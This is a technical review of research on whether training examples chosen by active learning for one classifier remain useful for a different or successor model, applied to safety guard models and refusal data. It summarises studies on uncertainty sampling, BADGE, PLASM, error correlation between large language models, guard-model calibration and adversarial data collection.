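Oddly, the searched orders for different architectures had fewer examples in common than the standard rules' selections did. Whichever model applied them, the standard rules kept selecting short requests and rare intents and soon used up the supply. The searched orders stayed close to the pool's mix of lengths and intents, and apparently the pool contained many good sets of 160. Two models can therefore select mostly different examples, and each model's set can still be useful for the other. This is evidence against using overlap to measure transfer, just as Tomanek and Morik's results are evidence against using similarity.

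Zhou and colleagues used their finding to change the standard rules so that each picked from whichever group of inputs was most under-represented so far, such as requests of a certain length. Performance rose by about 3% on average. They did not report whether the new selections also transferred better.

The search also showed that an order tuned to a network with one random starting point worked less well for the same architecture with a different starting point. By this standard, even retraining an unchanged guard on the same labels produces a slightly different successor. A nearly perfect order can lose more usefulness from such a change than a rough one, so the effect may be too small to notice with ordinary uncertainty sampling.

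Results from computer vision are mixed too. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2022) found that uncertainty, diversity and committee methods all gave inconsistent gains over random data, even under identical experimental conditions. This finding concerns whether selection helps before any change of model.

### What carries over to rare harmful content

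None of these experiments used safety data, which differs from their data most in its mix of classes. The movie and subjectivity datasets have equal numbers of both classes, so they can't show whether selecting by uncertainty finds more examples of a rare class, the benefit most likely to remain after a change of guard model.

TREC does have a rare class, with 95 of its 5,952 questions, but results on that class barely affect overall accuracy. The fifth of the dataset used for testing would contain about 19 such questions among 1,190, so getting all of them right instead of none would raise accuracy by 1.6 points. Similarly, if 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a guard that catches 80 of them instead of 40 gains only 0.4 points of accuracy, as long as its false alarms don't change. An accuracy table like the one above could therefore hide the improvement a safety team is looking for.

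The results closest to the safety case are the more encouraging ones. Selections transferred reasonably well in entity tagging, where names are a minority of the words, and on the alarm requests, where one intent made up more than half of the examples and six others shared the rest. The standard rules also picked many of the same rare intents regardless of the model, which suggests that unlike models can agree on where the rare examples are. But attackers routinely word requests to mislead a guard, which nobody does when asking to silence an alarm. Zhou and colleagues also weighted each intent's score by how common it was, whereas a guard's developer would want nearly the opposite. Their best orders may have followed the pool's mix partly because this weighting gives little credit for doing well on rare intents.

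The models' age could bias the results in either direction. An SVM that ignores word order and an LSTM that processes whole sentences probably differ more than two transformers would, so these experiments may overstate how much less useful a training set becomes when a company replaces its guard. But they may also understate it, because most of the classifiers started with little more than word vectors, while a new guard has been extensively pretrained and may gain little from the examples its predecessor was uncertain about. Experiments with BERT-type models are closer to that situation.

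For refusal data, the experiments can inform only the choice of prompts, because none of them trained a model on written responses.

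## Experiments with pretrained transformers

Two studies tested replacing one pretrained transformer with another, as a company would likely do when upgrading its guard model, and reached different conclusions. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2022) found that the new model did clearly worse when a model from another family had selected its training data. Jelenić and colleagues found "no significant risk" in reusing selected data, especially in larger amounts.

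Both studies used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which share an architecture and have 110 to 125 million parameters each, but were pretrained differently. BERT learned to fill in hidden words in a text, and RoBERTa did the same with more text and better-tuned settings. ELECTRA learned to spot words that another network had swapped for plausible alternatives.

### When a smaller relative selects the data

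Annotators have to wait while the acquisition model retrains and rescores the pool, so developers want that model to be small. They can get a small model through distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, a student of BERT, is 60% faster than BERT and keeps about 97% of its performance.

Shelmanov, Puzyrev and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Sequence Tagging with Deep Pre-trained Models*, tested on entity tagging whether one model can select training sentences for another. When DistilBERT selected sentences for BERT, BERT did as well as when it selected its own. When DistilBERT selected for ELECTRA, or ELECTRA for DistilBERT, the gain over random data shrank substantially, though a notable gain remained. The gain from selection can be large. With the best selection method, ELECTRA needed 20% of one collection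 to come within 1% of its full-data score, compared with more than 44% under random selection.

Tsvigun and Shelmanov's group then added two classification datasets, AG News (120,000 news articles on four topics) and IMDb (25,000 film reviews). In every experiment, the successor did significantly worse with data selected by a distilled model of another family than with data it selected itself. Full-size BERT and ELECTRA also selected poorly for each other, so the small size of the distilled models was not the cause. The loss largely disappeared when the selecting model was distilled from the successor.

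To explain this, Tsvigun and colleagues trained several transformers on 1% of AG News. Each model then scored its uncertainty about each remaining article as one minus the probability it gave the most likely label. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores. Every model's scores correlated most strongly with those of its own teacher or student, except DistilRoBERTa's, which correlated slightly more with DistilBERT's than with those of its teacher, RoBERTa.

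The explanation is plausible because similar scores should lead to similar selections, but the matrix is limited evidence for it. It covers one dataset at one stage of training. It also compares scores across nearly 119,000 articles, while a round of selection takes only the 1,200 most uncertain. Two models could score the easy articles similarly and still select different hard ones.

The selecting model also doesn't always have to be similar to the model that trains on the data. In *Selection via Proxy* (2019), small networks selected training data for a large network nearly as well as the large network did itself, on three image datasets and two sets of Amazon reviews. One of the small networks used on the reviews was FastText, which has little in common with the 29-layer convolutional network that trained on its selections.

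### Machine labels for the rest of the pool

A developer can't distil a guard that doesn't exist yet, so using the successor's own student works only when the successor is already known. Tsvigun and colleagues propose a method called PLASM for other cases:

1. The developer distils a large model, such as BERT, into a small one, such as DistilBERT.
2. The small model selects examples over several rounds, and people label them.
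3. The developer trains the large model on those labels.
4. The large model labels everything left in the pool.
5. A filter discards the most doubtful machine labels. If the large model gets 92% of a held-out set right, the filter discards 8%.
6. The successor, which can be of any type, trains on the human labels and the surviving machine labels together.

Suppose people have labelled 7,200 AG News articles. The large model labels the other 112,800, and a filter removes 8% of these, leaving 103,776. Human labels then make up 6.5% of the successor's training set. The selection suits the large model, and most of its effect on the successor comes through the labels that model produces.

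PLASM usually worked as well as letting the successor select its own data, and sometimes slightly better. In an entity-tagging test, ELECTRA recovered the whole loss even though the machine labels came from BERT, generally the weaker tagger. Each round also took over 30% less time with DistilBERT than with ELECTRA, so annotators waited less.

Two ablations, each changing one part of the method, show why the pairing in steps 2 and 3 matters. When DistilBERT both selected the data and produced the machine labels, ELECTRA did worse, especially early on. When ELECTRA produced its own labels for the data DistilBERT selected, part of the original loss remained. The labelling model therefore has to be both strong and closely related to the model that selected the data. Filtering also helped. The main version uses TracIn, which finds probable labelling errors by tracing how training examples affect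 a model's predictions. This worked slightly better than discarding the most uncertain labels.

The method can fail when the labelling model is much weaker than the successor and the filter is too lenient. The successor may then do better with the human labels alone. Tsvigun and colleagues suggest training the successor both ways and keeping whichever version does better on held-out data.

That condition is a concern for safety data, because developers replace a guard partly to get a much stronger one. Machine labels can also pass on the old guard's mistakes. Uncertainty sampling leaves out attacks that the guard confidently scored as safe, like the 30 in the earlier example, but PLASM would add them to the training set labeled "safe", unless training on the human labels had already corrected the scores. A filter based on uncertainty would not remove them. A held-out test would reveal the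 problem only if it contained similar attacks.

*FAMIE* (2022) addresses the mismatch between the selecting model and the main model during annotation. While people label one batch, the main model trains on the labels collected so far, and the software then distils it again into the small selecting model. This keeps the selecting model close to the main model, but it too requires the developer to have the main model from the start.

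### Seventy-two transfers

Jelenić and colleagues used each of their three models to select data for the other two. They tried three selection methods on four datasets, for a total of 72 transfers, and repeated each from 20 different starting sets. Each round added 50 labels, up to 1,500. They compared the successor's average F1 score over the run with its average when trained on randomly selected data, and called a difference positive or negative only if it was statistically significant.

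The table counts, in order, the transfers that did worse than random data, did not differ significantly from it, or did better. Core-set is a pure diversity method that picks examples to cover the model's internal representation of the pool. BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty.

| Who selected the data | Whole run | Without the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, by entropy | 11 / 3 / 10 | 3 / 2 / 19 |
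| Another model, by core-set | 4 / 10 / 10 | 2 / 6 / 16 |
| Another model, by BADGE | 2 / 2 / 20 | 0 / 3 / 21 |
| Another model, all methods | 17 / 15 / 40 | 5 / 11 / 56 |
| The successor itself, all methods | 2 / 9 / 25 | 1 / 2 / 33 |

Data selected by entropy did significantly worse than random data in only one of 12 cases when the model that selected it was also trained on it, but in 11 of 24 when a different model was trained on it. So changing the model caused most of the harm. Jelenić and colleagues count a tie with random data as a successful transfer, which makes 55 of the 72 transfers successful. A developer would probably be less satisfied with a tie, because active learning takes extra work to set up.

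The number of labels made a large difference. On TREC, the question dataset, 8 of 18 transfers were negative over the whole run, but none were negative when the first 500 labels were left out. On AG News, the count fell from 7 to 3. These results are much stronger evidence than the experiments by Lowell and colleagues that larger selections transfer better.

Part of the improvement could come from overlap, since any two large selections from a small pool will share examples, and 1,500 labels cover more than a quarter of TREC's training questions. Overlap can't be the main reason on AG News, where Jelenić and colleagues labelled only 7.5% of 20,000 articles. All four pools are much smaller than a million logged prompts, and it is unclear whether 500 labels would be enough for a pool of that size. Its harmful prompts are likely to be more varied than AG News's four topics.

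Safety data resemble CoLA more than they resemble the other three datasets. CoLA has two classes, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, in a ratio of roughly 70 to 30, and its results were the weakest of the four. At the full 1,500 labels, 4 of 18 transfers beat random data, 11 tied and 3 did worse. Selection hardly helped the selecting models either, with gains in 4 of 9 cases, so the change of model only partly explains the weak results.

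CoLA also shows how an unbalanced selection can cause false alarms. Entropy strongly favoured the rarer class, and RoBERTa, trained on the selected examples, assigned that class too often. Its F1 score fell sharply once or twice in each run, until later rounds restored the balance. If labelling for a guard stopped at one of those low points, the next guard would inherit the unbalanced set.

### How BADGE spreads its choices

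Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, designed BADGE to stop a batch from filling up with near-duplicates. It first takes the model's own best guess as the label of each unlabelled example. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on that label would make to the model's last layer. For each possible label $i$, the gradient has a block

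$$g_i(x)=\big(p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=\hat y]\big)\,z(x)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$, $\hat y$ is the most likely label, and $z(x)$ is the model's representation of the text just before the last layer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[i=\hat y]$ is 1 for the most likely label and 0 for the others. Ash and colleagues proved that no other label would give a shorter gradient than $\hat y$ does, so the length of the gradient for $\hat y$ is a conservative estimate of how much the model could learn from the example.

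With two labels, the gradient's length is proportional to the probability of the less likely label. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.48 gets a long gradient, one at 0.90 a short one, and one at 0.03 a very short one. A gradient's direction depends on how the model represents the prompt's subject.

BADGE then draws examples one at a time, each with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Once the batch contains the question about mixing cleaning products, 200 rewordings of it have hardly any chance of being drawn because their gradients are nearly identical to that question's. An uncertain prompt on a different subject still has a good chance of being drawn.

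BADGE's sampling gives confident predictions a small chance of being selected, unlike a strict ranking. Suppose two prompts have representations of equal length, and the nearest gradient already in the batch is close to zero for both. A prompt scored at 0.48 is then $(0.48/0.03)^2$, or 256, times as likely to be chosen next as one scored at 0.03. BADGE therefore spreads labels along the decision boundary but still mostly misses attacks that the guard confidently scores as harmless.

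Jelenić and colleagues think this spread is why BADGE transfers well. They speculate that models share a boundary but are unsure about different parts of it. If so, entropy sampling starts with a different part for each model and needs many rounds to cover the rest, while BADGE samples along the whole boundary in every round.

They tested part of this account with a measure called acquisition sequence mismatch. It compares the batches that two models select in the same round:

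$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|B_t|}\min_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{i=1}^{|B_t|}d\big(x_A^i,x_B^i\big)$$

There are $T$ rounds, with $|B_t|$ texts per batch in round $t$. An algorithm pairs each text in model A's batch with one in model B's to minimize the total distance $d$. The measure averages those distances within each round and then over all rounds. Two models can therefore have a low mismatch without selecting any of the same texts, if the texts they select are similar.

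Lower mismatch went with better transfer on all four datasets, but the correlations were weak (−0.11 on the subjectivity data, −0.19 on CoLA, −0.27 on AG News and −0.38 on TREC). Even the strongest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in rank. The choice of selection method significantly affected the mismatch, but the choice of models did not. BADGE had the lowest mismatch, as expected. Core-set had the highest but still produced far fewer negative transfers than entropy, so selecting examples in a similar sequence can't be the only thing that makes a set reusable.

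The measure would need changing for safety data because it represents a text by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order and most of the context. "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" would be close neighbours, though a guard model has to treat them differently.

### The disagreement is smaller than it looks

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers make different comparisons. Tsvigun and colleagues mainly compare a transferred set with the one the successor would have selected for itself, while Jelenić and colleagues compare it with a random set. In the earlier invented example, the guard trained on an inherited set does three percentage points worse than it would with its own selection, but three points better than with random data. Shelmanov and colleagues' results for DistilBERT and ELECTRA follow the same pattern. The transferred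 set improved on random data, but by less than the successor's own selection did.

The studies also covered different amounts of labelled data. Tsvigun and colleagues started with 1,200 labelled articles on AG News, a number that Jelenić and colleagues reached only near the end of their runs. Most of the AG News tests therefore fall in the range where transferred sets usually beat random ones, but the successor's own selection still did better. Adding labels seems to make a transferred set less likely to do worse than a random one well before it makes the set as good as the successor's own selection.

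Where the two papers can be compared directly, they agree reasonably well. In both, ELECTRA was the hardest successor to select data for. It accounts for the two losses that Tsvigun and colleagues single out as largest, and for nine of the 17 negative transfers that Jelenić and colleagues found. Tsvigun and colleagues also report one case that was worse than random selection, when a simple convolutional network was trained on AG News articles selected by DistilBERT. Lowell and colleagues tested this kind of swap between unlike models.

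For a developer deciding what to label, the comparison with random data matters more. The transformer results are fairly encouraging on that comparison, except for small sets selected by entropy alone. The comparison with the successor's own selection is useful later, because it shows how much a new round of labelling might add.

### Evidence from current language models

The models in these experiments are typical of active learning in practice. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* collected details of 33 annotation projects since 2020. Uncertainty sampling was the most common method. Most projects used models about the size of BERT, and only two used models with a billion parameters or more. Current guard models such as Qwen3Guard can be much larger than BERT. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the transfers between model families with current large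 language models as the classifiers.

The experiment closest to this question is in *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-style models of different widths on the same text, then used the narrowest to select AG News articles for the widest, which was 16 times as wide. The widest model was only 0.14 percentage points less accurate with these articles than with articles it selected itself. However, the training set already contained 5,000 labelled articles, and each model added just 250 from a pool of 512. Even two random selections of that size would share about 122 articles. The models also came from one family, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

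Bergna and colleagues also tested networks that classify handwritten digits. The results again show that two models need not agree for a selection to transfer. Under a standard training set-up, the small and large networks' rankings of the unlabelled images were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. Yet the large network reached 92.0% accuracy when trained on the small network's selection, compared with 91.0% on its own selection and 90.1% on random images. Under another set-up the correlation was higher, at 0.38, but the small network's selection was no better than random.

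Other recent evidence comes from studies of instruction tuning, which trains a language model to respond well to requests. These studies select examples by their estimated value for training, not by uncertainty. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that several selected sets ranked similarly in usefulness for Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.82.

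Results conflict on whether data selected with one model family helps another. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) reports that a selection made with a Qwen model gave a Llama model no advantage over sampling at random within each subject area. The advantage returned when the researchers kept Qwen's mix of subjects but recalculated each example's value with Llama, so only the mix was reusable in that case. But *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) found that data selected with a small Qwen model also substantially improved Llama and ChatGLM models.

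*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested entropy-based selection of prompts for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, this selection gave little or no improvement over random prompts. Refusal data are used in this kind of training, so selecting them by uncertainty may bring little benefit even for the model whose uncertainty was measured.

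Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found much the same when they trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to answer multiple-choice questions. They tried five ways of selecting the hardest examples, but random selection was often the best method. Accuracy fell as the selected set's mix of content diverged from that of the full data, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Grouping the data into clusters and taking one example from each did at least as well as random selection on the single tasks, and beat every other method on a large and varied instruction-tuning collection.

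These findings apply less directly to guard models. The scores that Pandia and colleagues tested, such as the probability the model gives the right answer, mostly require knowing that answer, so a developer couldn't use them to choose which examples to label. Pandia and colleagues also note that selecting hard examples has worked for smaller models that choose from a fixed set of labels. A guard built on a large language model has features of both cases, since it chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" but has billions of parameters and extensive pretraining.

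## Whether large language models find the same examples uncertain or useful

If two models are uncertain about the same prompts, a training set selected by one should suit the other. Bergna and colleagues found with image classifiers that a selection can transfer without this agreement, but agreement would give a developer some reason to expect transfer. Tsvigun and colleagues measured agreement for BERT-type models. The measurements on large language models mostly use exam-style questions, and none of those below compares guard models.

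### Which questions are hard

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* They gave 500 problems from each of two competition maths collections to eight models from several families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They then checked how well one model's uncertainty about a problem predicted the share of the other models that got it wrong.

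The answer depended on the measure of uncertainty. One measure gives the model seven wordings of the same problem and counts how often pairs of answers disagree. Its rank correlation with the other models' failures was 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on the other. In one case, Qwen3-8B solved the original problem, but the rewordings produced option E twice, option A three times and no usable answer twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary, had a correlation of 0.51 on both collections. For the average entropy of each token (a word or part of a word) in the written solution, the correlation was only about 0.25.

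If two models' uncertainty scores follow bell curves with a rank correlation of 0.5, about a third of the prompts in one model's most uncertain tenth are also in the other's. The overlap is about a fifth at a correlation of 0.25, and a tenth if the scores are unrelated. It is smaller still when a script selects only 1,000 prompts from a million.

A guard model's entropy covers only its possible verdicts. This makes it more like semantic entropy than like an average over a long solution, so the higher figures are probably the better guide. However, Bao and colleagues compared uncertainty with other models' failures, and a model can fail a problem without being uncertain about it.

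Other tests also find moderate agreement. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.46 between seven models' scores on 58 word puzzles. Small and large Qwen models agreed only modestly, so a larger model from the same family may well struggle with different examples. In *RELIC* (2025), models judged whether strings followed the rules of a grammar. Most agreed on which strings were hard, but GPT-4.1 mini and nano differed, probably because they tended to answer yes. A guard that tends to answer "unsafe" could likewise differ from its successor on which examples are hard.

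Questions that trip up mainly one model family seem to be rare, at least on benchmarks. Across 30 models and 35,550 questions, *RankLLM* (2026) found 246 questions (0.7%) where one family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by the strength of the failing models.

### Which mistakes models share

More studies measure whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

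More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. In the first dataset, agreement was about 14 points higher when both models' accuracy was one standard deviation above average, but only 2 points higher when they shared a developer. In the second, the same difference in accuracy was associated with 5 points more agreement, compared with 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared architecture.

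This measure would be useless for a guard with two labels, because two wrong verdicts on the same prompt are always identical. A more suitable one is error consistency, which asks whether two models are right and wrong on the same examples more often than chance would produce:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose an old guard and a new guard each misjudge 100 of the same 1,000 prompts. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.94, then $k$ is 0.67, and the new guard repeats 70 of the old guard's 100 mistakes, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent.

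Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency into a measure called CAPA, which also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. They applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that models with a common origin wouldn't inflate the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

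CAPA can't show whether two models are uncertain about the same examples. It calculates agreement on an example by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and adding up the products. If the older guard model gives a prompt a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, that sum is 0.5 whether the newer one gives it 0.5 or 0.99. The trend Goel and colleagues found therefore concerns shared errors, and shared uncertainty is only a plausible inference from it.

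Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether stronger models err more alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Some wrong answers are likely for any model, so the study used the other models' answers to estimate how often a pair's errors would coincide by chance. Pairs' errors still coincided more often than that. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose writing had the least structure in common, measured by how well their texts compressed together. However, the main analysis controls for capability, so it doesn't test whether errors become more alike as models get stronger.

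Two other papers give very different figures for the same two model families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.74. Some of that agreement may come from events that surprised everyone. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two did far better than the other models on 62 tasks, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.12. A cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90, which is the reverse of the trend Goel's group found. A correlation measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to another kind, and moderation differs from the tasks in both papers.

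If guards grow more alike, prompts that were hard for the old guard are more likely to be hard for the new one, so their labels keep more of their value. But the new guard is also more likely to share the old one's confident mistakes. Uncertainty sampling leaves out confident mistakes, so a fresh round of selection would miss the shared ones again.

Machine labels could also become less useful for later models. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. A method such as PLASM, in which an older model labels the rest of the pool, may therefore improve a successor less if the two models make similar mistakes.

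### Estimators that work on another model

Two recent papers transferred a tool for estimating uncertainty, but not a training set, from one model to another. Both score the tool by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two right answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

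*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) presents an estimator called MetaUE. The researchers calculated an uncertainty score from the numbers a language model produces while it writes an answer, then trained a small network to predict that score from the prompt alone.

On three question-answering datasets, an estimator trained on Gemma4-4B's scores had an AUROC of 0.705 to 0.723 when applied to Qwen3.5-4B, about 0.01 lower than the 0.717 to 0.733 of Qwen's own estimator. The drop was larger in the reverse direction, where Qwen's estimator had an AUROC of 0.576 to 0.675 on Gemma and Gemma's own had 0.617 to 0.719. Tomanek and Morik found a similar asymmetry in training sets.

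Because MetaUE is never given an answer, its success suggests that the two models have trouble with many of the same questions. Changing the subject could hurt performance much more than changing the model. For Qwen, an estimator trained on medical records scored only 0.584 on general conversations, compared with 0.724 for one trained on such conversations. New kinds of attack might likewise be a bigger problem for a guard's developer than a new base model.

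*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator that reads a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. When trained on one model's answers and tested on other models, the estimator had an average AUROC of 0.672 to 0.759, depending on which model it was trained on. Training it on three models' answers together raised the AUROC to 0.878.

That comparison overstates the benefit of pooling, because the pooled version had more data and was trained on answers from the same models it was tested on. A fairer test, with training on two models and testing on the third, gave 0.843. That is 0.08 to 0.17 higher than training on a single source, though part of the gain may still come from the extra data. In a later version, Hayes and colleagues added answers from three weaker models to those from four strong ones, and the average AUROC on eleven unfamiliar models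 rose from 0.649 to 0.814.

*Pinocchio* is weaker evidence than MetaUE that models find the same questions hard, because most of its estimator's signal came from the answer. When the researchers blanked out the question, AUROC fell only from 0.863 to 0.805. The estimator apparently learned what wrong answers look like, so a developer choosing which prompts to label would have to generate an answer to each prompt before using it.

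### Small models that select data for large ones

Two methods from 2024 used small models to select instruction data for larger ones, to save money. Superfiltering relies on the finding that weak and strong models give consistent scores for the difficulty of instructions, so a model as small as GPT-2 can filter data for a much larger one. Dheeraj Mekala and colleagues reported that a model with 350 million parameters could select useful hard examples for one with 13 billion.

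Superfiltering has worked reasonably well on newer models. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples selected from each of three collections. Superfiltering beat random selection in all six combinations of model and collection, by 2.3 to 5.4 points on Llama and by about one point on Qwen.

Their own method is closer to uncertainty sampling. The model writes five answers to each instruction, with settings that encourage variety. An instruction scores high when its answers differ widely and in several ways. To keep the set varied, the method groups the instructions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and takes the highest scorers from each. It doesn't need reference answers, so a developer could use it to choose prompts before anyone had written responses.

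They also tested each model on the other's selection from one collection of 52,000 examples. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding.

| Model trained | Random set | Other model's selection | Own selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.76 | 68.63 | 69.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.06 | 50.19 | 50.85 |

With data selected by the other model, Qwen kept 81% of its gain over random data and Llama kept 86%. Transfer was weakest in coding, where Qwen kept only about a third of its gain.

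This result is encouraging, but it depends on choosing the right number of clusters. The transfer test used the only one of four cluster counts that clearly beat random selection. On the same collection, Llama's score with its own selection was 50.85 at that count, but 46.23 with 500 clusters and 45.91 with 2,000, about the same as with random data. A developer who chose a different count might have had no gain to transfer.

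Results with other methods are no more consistent. SelectIT uses a model's uncertainty to help judge the quality of examples, rather than picking the uncertain ones. It did worse than random data in all six of Li and colleagues' comparisons. But when Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it with Llama 2 7B in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, it scored 37.2, compared with 35.7 for a random tenth of the same 52,000-example collection.

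Random selection is also a hard baseline to beat. Chen and colleagues found that four of five models did better when trained on a random tenth of the collection than on all of it. Their own method, which selects examples by comparing the network's internal activity on them with its activity on examples of a desired skill, beat the random tenth on all five models.

With larger pools, the advantage of selection may disappear. In a 2024 paper subtitled *Random Selection Is Almost All You Need*, Tingyu Xia and colleagues tested pools of around a million examples and found that methods in which a model scores the data without outside help rarely did significantly better than random selection. If selection doesn't help the model that did the selecting, there is no benefit to carry over to a later model.

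Unlike logged prompts, the examples in these pools are mostly ordinary instructions that someone has already paired with good responses. A random sample therefore contains plenty worth learning from, which isn't true of a pool where harmful prompts are rare. The finding probably applies better to the ordinary requests in a refusal set, which teach a model when to comply, than to a guard's search for rare attacks.

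### Overconfident guard models

A guard model's uncertainty can rank examples poorly even when the model stays the same. If a guard is well calibrated, about 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guards and found that they tended to be overconfident. Their probabilities were especially unreliable on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

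Overconfidence alone need not change which prompts are selected. Suppose a guard doubles the log-odds of every score, so that two prompts it should score at 0.75 and 0.91 come out at 0.90 and 0.99. The first is still the more uncertain, and a prompt at 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the script picks the same prompts as it would with accurate scores. Temperature scaling, a common repair, corrects this kind of overconfidence by dividing all the log-odds by the same number. With two labels, it improves the probabilities but leaves the selection unchanged.

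In practice, too, calibration can improve without ranking improving. Hayes and colleagues asked models to state how confident they were in their answers. A standard correction cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.299 to 0.034, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, stayed at 0.610.

A model's bias towards one label affects which prompts are selected, because it shifts the harm probability at which the model is most uncertain. If a developer treats Llama Guard's score for a blank prompt as neutral, the most uncertain prompts are those with a harm probability near 0.245, and a script that selects prompts near 0.5 will choose the wrong ones. If the developer instead uses the score for the single word "unsafe", the most uncertain prompts are those near 0.818. It isn't obvious which correction a developer should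 trust.

Overconfidence is harder to correct when it is worse on some kinds of prompt. Zhu and colleagues report a similar problem with Llama 3 on medical records, where their uncertainty score was nearly the same for good and bad answers. They suspect that training on human preferences had sharpened the model's probabilities in both cases. If jailbreaks also make a guard model misleadingly confident, they drop to the bottom of the labelling list, and rescaling every score by the same factor doesn't change their position.

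## Examples written to fool an earlier model

Adversarial data collection can find the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses. People write examples for a model, see its answer immediately, and keep trying until it gets one wrong. Other people usually check the labels, and the developer trains the next model on the results.

Suppose a guard calls a prompt unsafe when its score is above 0.5, and four harmful prompts score 0.03, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.97. Uncertainty sampling would pick the prompts at 0.45 and 0.55. Someone trying to fool the guard would succeed with the prompts at 0.03 and 0.45, because the guard calls both safe. Examples that fool the guard therefore include both confident and narrow errors, but leave out uncertain cases it got right, such as the prompt at 0.55.

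The writers also invent the examples rather than drawing them from a pool, so no example has a selection probability and weighting can't correct the set. The closest equivalent to a random baseline is the same number of examples written without trying to fool a model.

### Questions that beat a weaker model

In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues asked whether such data go out of date as models improve. Crowdworkers read a passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the question, and the worker won if the words in the two answers overlapped by less than 40%. The researchers collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models: BiDAF (an older network built from LSTMs), BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa 44%.

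The researchers trained each model on each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard collection. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 score, which measures how closely the words of its answers match the right ones. Like SQuAD, Natural Questions is a collection that people made without trying to fool a model.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
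|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The training set written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, worked almost as well as the set written to fool RoBERTa itself when tested on questions that had fooled RoBERTa (39.9 versus 41.0). The BiDAF set worked better on every other test.

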